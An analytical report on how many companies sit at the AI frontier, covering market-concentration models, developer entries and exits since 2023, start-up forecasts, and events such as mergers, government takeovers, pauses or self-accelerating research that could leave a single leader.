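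Suppose the market has room for six developers today and training costs grow 2.4-fold a year. If profits before training costs double every year, there is room for five developers after one year and three or four after three years. If those profits grow by only 50% a year, there is room for one after three years. Real companies would not follow this formula closely, because investors may fund losses for a long time and Google can pay for its models with advertising revenue. Even so, the formula suggests that rising costs alone would reduce the number of frontier developers over several years.

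So far the market has become less concentrated. When Korinek and Vipra wrote the first version of their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and at the end of that year OpenAI and Microsoft together had 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 on the leaderboard now called Arena. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the HHI of the market for running language models fell by 54% in three years, which raises the effective number of sellers from 2.2 to about 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%.

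The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of them offered the best performance available at some price level, up from two about three years earlier. A cheap, middling model can meet that test, so not all eight are rivals to the leader.

Frontier model development has become concentrated in fewer countries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, uses a broad definition of frontier model that covers 164 releases in 2025. The effective number of developers was about 20. The effective number of countries fell from 3.4 in 2023 to 1.8 in 2026, as the United States and China came to produce nearly all the models.

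Older industries suggest that this openness may not last. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) models an industry in which many small companies enter, a few discover how to produce at scale, and most of the rest leave. Companies entered the American car industry in large numbers for two decades before its shakeout, and the industry became concentrated around the Second World War. The market for personal computer operating systems went from several competitors to 90% Windows in about ten years.

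The speed of the fall depends on how much larger the winners become. Few companies have to leave if success makes a company only slightly more efficient, but if it makes a company vastly more efficient, many companies enter and then many leave quickly. Beraja and Buera find that among American digital and AI companies backed by venture capital, large firms in the median industry are 40 times the size of small ones, compared with 33 times in the car industry at its peak. This is only a rough guide to frontier AI, because the data leave out Google and Meta and cover many kinds of product.

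In their model, companies can have an especially strong incentive to enter just before the shakeout, so a count used as a warning may rise shortly before it falls. They also advise governments in such industries to wait and promote competition only if the industry becomes too concentrated. That is reasonable advice about prices, but it assumes that the government can still act after one company has won.

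Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the prediction of monopoly. They accept that only three or four companies build the best models, but argue that others can match any model six months later for a fraction of the cost. They also argue that user data no longer gives leaders a growing advantage, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems in virtual environments. These are good reasons to expect that customers will keep having a choice, but they are much less reassuring about the concentration of power, since a company six months behind may be too late to stop a leader.

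Customers could also find it harder to switch developers. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* points out that models are fairly interchangeable today, but predicts that developers will move into business applications, which are harder for customers to leave. A leading developer whose customers couldn't easily switch would have steadier income to spend on its next model.

### Who has joined and left since 2023

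| Date | Change at or near the frontier |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and leads for about a year |
| March 2024 | Anthropic briefly tops the Arena ratings; Microsoft hires most of Inflection's staff |
| August 2024 | xAI reaches the top three on Arena, 17 months after its founding |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4, then has nothing better for a year |
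| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI, later renamed SpaceXAI |
| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark |
| July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, about four months behind the leader |

Inflection's exit was the most abrupt. In 2024, Microsoft paid $650 million for a licence to the start-up's technology and hired its co-founders and most of its employees. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, as did Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in all three deals. Inflection was still on Epoch AI's list of developers above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, 15 months after losing most of its staff, because the list records what a company has trained, not what it can still do.

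Meta's decline was slow, and Muse Spark reversed most of it in a day. Meta could afford to fail for a year because its income comes from advertising. A start-up with the same record would probably have run out of investors.

xAI's rise shows how fast a newcomer can arrive when its owner is willing to spend heavily. Its absorption into SpaceX did not remove a developer, since the lab went on training models under the same controlling owner, Elon Musk. The bigger threat to its place is SpaceX's business of renting compute to Anthropic and Google. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, suggested that SpaceX should probably give up on its own models and sell the compute instead. If SpaceX did that, the first sign would be a growing share of its data centres under contract to rivals.

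Among the Chinese entrants, Alibaba was already a very large company, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were new ones that reached the six-month range, or came close to it, within about three years of their founding in 2023. Mistral, founded in Paris the same year, has not come as close on the Epoch Capabilities Index at any time since January 2025.

By some accounts the frontier shrank again in the autumn. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Benaich invests in AI start-ups and follows the industry closely, but his count depends as much on where he draws the line for the frontier as on any company dropping out, because SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese companies were all still releasing models.

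### When new companies might arrive

Several well-known researchers have left large labs to found their own start-ups. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated in October 2026 when six of these start-ups might have a frontier model.

- **Safe Superintelligence**, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had released no models, papers or products, and a launch rumoured for August did not happen.
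- **Thinking Machines**, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had released models that scored 25 and 26 on Artificial Analysis's index, when the top five scored 54 to 58 and the best open-weight model 46.
- **Reflection AI** had a 10% chance of reaching the frontier by June 2028, 25% by September 2029 and 50% by October 2031.
- **Ineffable Intelligence**, founded by David Silver of DeepMind, had raised $1.1 billion and released nothing. FutureSearch's median date was in 2036.
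- **AMI Labs** and **Discovery Loop**, which aim at something other than general-purpose language models, might never have a frontier model.

FutureSearch moved all six forecasts later to account for the general difficulty of catching up with richer companies. If it overestimated that difficulty, all six forecasts are too late. xAI is the obvious counterexample because it caught up in 17 months, while FutureSearch gives Reflection only about a one in ten chance of catching up within 20 months of the forecast. But few founders have Musk's money, and training runs cost several times what they did in 2024.

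These companies would therefore do little to offset a sudden fall in the number of frontier developers. If two of the current leaders dropped out in 2027, the most likely replacements would be companies already close behind, such as Meta, Alibaba or Moonshot.

### What keeps the number up

Repeating a result costs far less than getting it first. DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example, though its reported cost ranges from $294,000, in a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite, to just under $6 million. The lower figure covers only the stage that turned an existing DeepSeek model into R1, and the higher one covers the training of that earlier model. Neither includes staff or failed experiments. In the memory-chip scenario, the cost of reaching "good enough" ability falls towards $5 million by 2030, several thousand times less than the cost of a frontier run.

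Open weights help because a newcomer can start from a model that somebody else has paid for. But companies may share less once they are ahead. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a leading developer that can keep a rival out in two ways. It can reveal so little about its first model that the rival can't learn enough to enter profitably, or it can commit to low prices. The leader has a reason to prefer secrecy, because only secrecy lets it charge a monopoly price afterwards.

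Staff who leave a frontier developer take knowledge with them and can use it to start a competitor, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. But Korinek and Vipra note that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer must pay extra to attract them. None of the companies that departing researchers have founded since 2024 has reached the frontier.

Followers can also train on the answers of a leader's best model, but only while the leader sells access to it. Repeating an advance takes less effort than making it first, but this also depends on what leaders reveal, since rivals often learn that something is possible from seeing it done. If the leaders kept their strongest models private, both ways of catching up would become harder just when others most needed them.

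Governments can keep a developer going when investors wouldn't, since a state may care more about having its own frontier AI than about profit. China's latest chip fund was worth $47.5 billion when Korinek and Vipra wrote. With support like this, costs alone are unlikely to leave a single developer in the world, though they could easily leave only one or two in each country.

### What could cut it suddenly

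Four events could plausibly leave one developer without a close rival within a year: a merger of the top two, a government takeover, a pause that one company ignores, and a speedup in AI research at only one company. The warning times in the table are rough estimates.

| Cause | Warning time | Public data that would show it first | One developer left within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising training costs | Years | Chip contracts, data-centre construction | No |
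| Investors withdraw | Months to two years | Funding rounds, company filings, cancelled leases | Unlikely |
| Merger | Months, or none if one company hires another's staff | Announcements, filings, staff moves | Yes, if the top two merge |
| Suppliers withhold chips | None for rented chips, about a year for new ones | Cloud contracts, export rules | Unlikely |
| Government takeover | Days, after months of legal preparation | New laws and orders, defence contracts | Yes, within one country |
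| Rivals pause | Weeks to months | Company statements, release dates | Yes, if one carries on |
| Leader stops publishing | Possibly none | A gap in release dates | No, but it could hide one |
| AI speeds up research at one company | Days to months | Independent tests, new limits on customers | Yes |

A merger of Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026 would have cut the count at a four-month cut-off from two to one, while the effective number of developers by compute would have fallen only from 4.5 to 3.0. American law normally requires companies in a large merger to notify the government and wait 30 days, and a contested case takes much longer. A deal like Microsoft's with Inflection may avoid that wait, so the first sign would be a sudden movement of senior staff.

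Leaders of the main labs have discussed combining them deliberately. In October 2026 Sam Altman described three possible endings of the AI race to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One, which he called the "Demis plan" after Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, would merge the main labs or channel their research through one international consortium, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Altman reportedly favoured an international inspection agency instead. OpenAI planned to choose which path to back within a year, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), so such a merger would probably involve a long public debate.

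A fall in investors' confidence would hurt OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese start-ups first. Google and Meta could keep going on their other income, so the frontier would probably shrink to several large companies rather than to one. Signs of trouble may appear late in company filings. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, find that accounting practices may hide the true cost of keeping AI infrastructure up to date. For example, a company that spends $30 billion on chips and assumes they will last six years reports a cost of $5 billion a year. If it has to replace them after three, the real cost is $10 billion a year. Kshirsagar and Chen want companies to disclose how often they replace equipment.

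In the worst outcome Altman described, which he called "terrible", one company's self-improving AI makes it rich enough to cut its rivals off from chips. Buying that much of the supply would take large contracts, most of which become public long before the chips arrive. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI and Anthropic could use most of the world's compute within several years, which would be a slower version of this outcome with two winners.

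**Governments.** The United States has taken over a whole industry before. On 26 December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson announced that the government would run the country's railways, and two days later it put hundreds of competing companies under one director. Congress had passed the law that allowed this 16 months earlier, so an observer who followed the law would have had much more warning than the two days available to one who watched only the companies. The government gave the railways back in 1920.

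Some early signs of pressure on AI companies appeared in the autumn of 2026. The Information reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had vowed to impose export controls if AI labs didn't cooperate with the government. On 30 November Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A power to block is far short of a takeover, but it could still reduce the number of developers if officials used it against only some companies.

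**Pauses.** In August 2026, several leading labs seemed to be slowing down at once (Siegler 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). If everyone slows equally, the count stays the same. A short pause by one company matters little. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, which equals about 1.6 points of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent pace. A company level with the leader that stopped altogether would be 7 points behind after six months, or after three if the leader doubled its pace.

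Amodei also proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If this rule applied to American companies but not Chinese ones, Chinese companies would gain two or three months on them with each generation, and the number of developers near the frontier would probably rise.

**Research that feeds on itself.** Korinek and Vipra warned of this in 2024. By the earlier formula for a leader that accelerates alone to m times its old pace, a follower that starts L months behind falls a full six months of ordinary progress behind after

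t = (6 − L) / (m − 1) months

| Leader's pace | Follower starts 1 month behind | 3 months behind | 5 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 12.5 months | 7.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 10 times | 17 days | 10 days | 3 days |

METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace belongs in the middle row only if no rival has sped up too, and OpenAI's own figures show that it has sped up somewhat. In that row, a follower three months behind has about three months left. New models have typically held the record for about seven weeks, so the public might see two record-breaking releases in that time, too few to tell a trend from a one-off success.

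At ten times the old pace, public data would be almost useless, because estimates of compute appear months late and even model releases come weeks apart. The earliest outside evidence might be a company raising prices or limiting customers' use to free chips for research, but it could also do either for ordinary commercial reasons. Independent testers inside the companies could report the change within days if their agreements allowed it.
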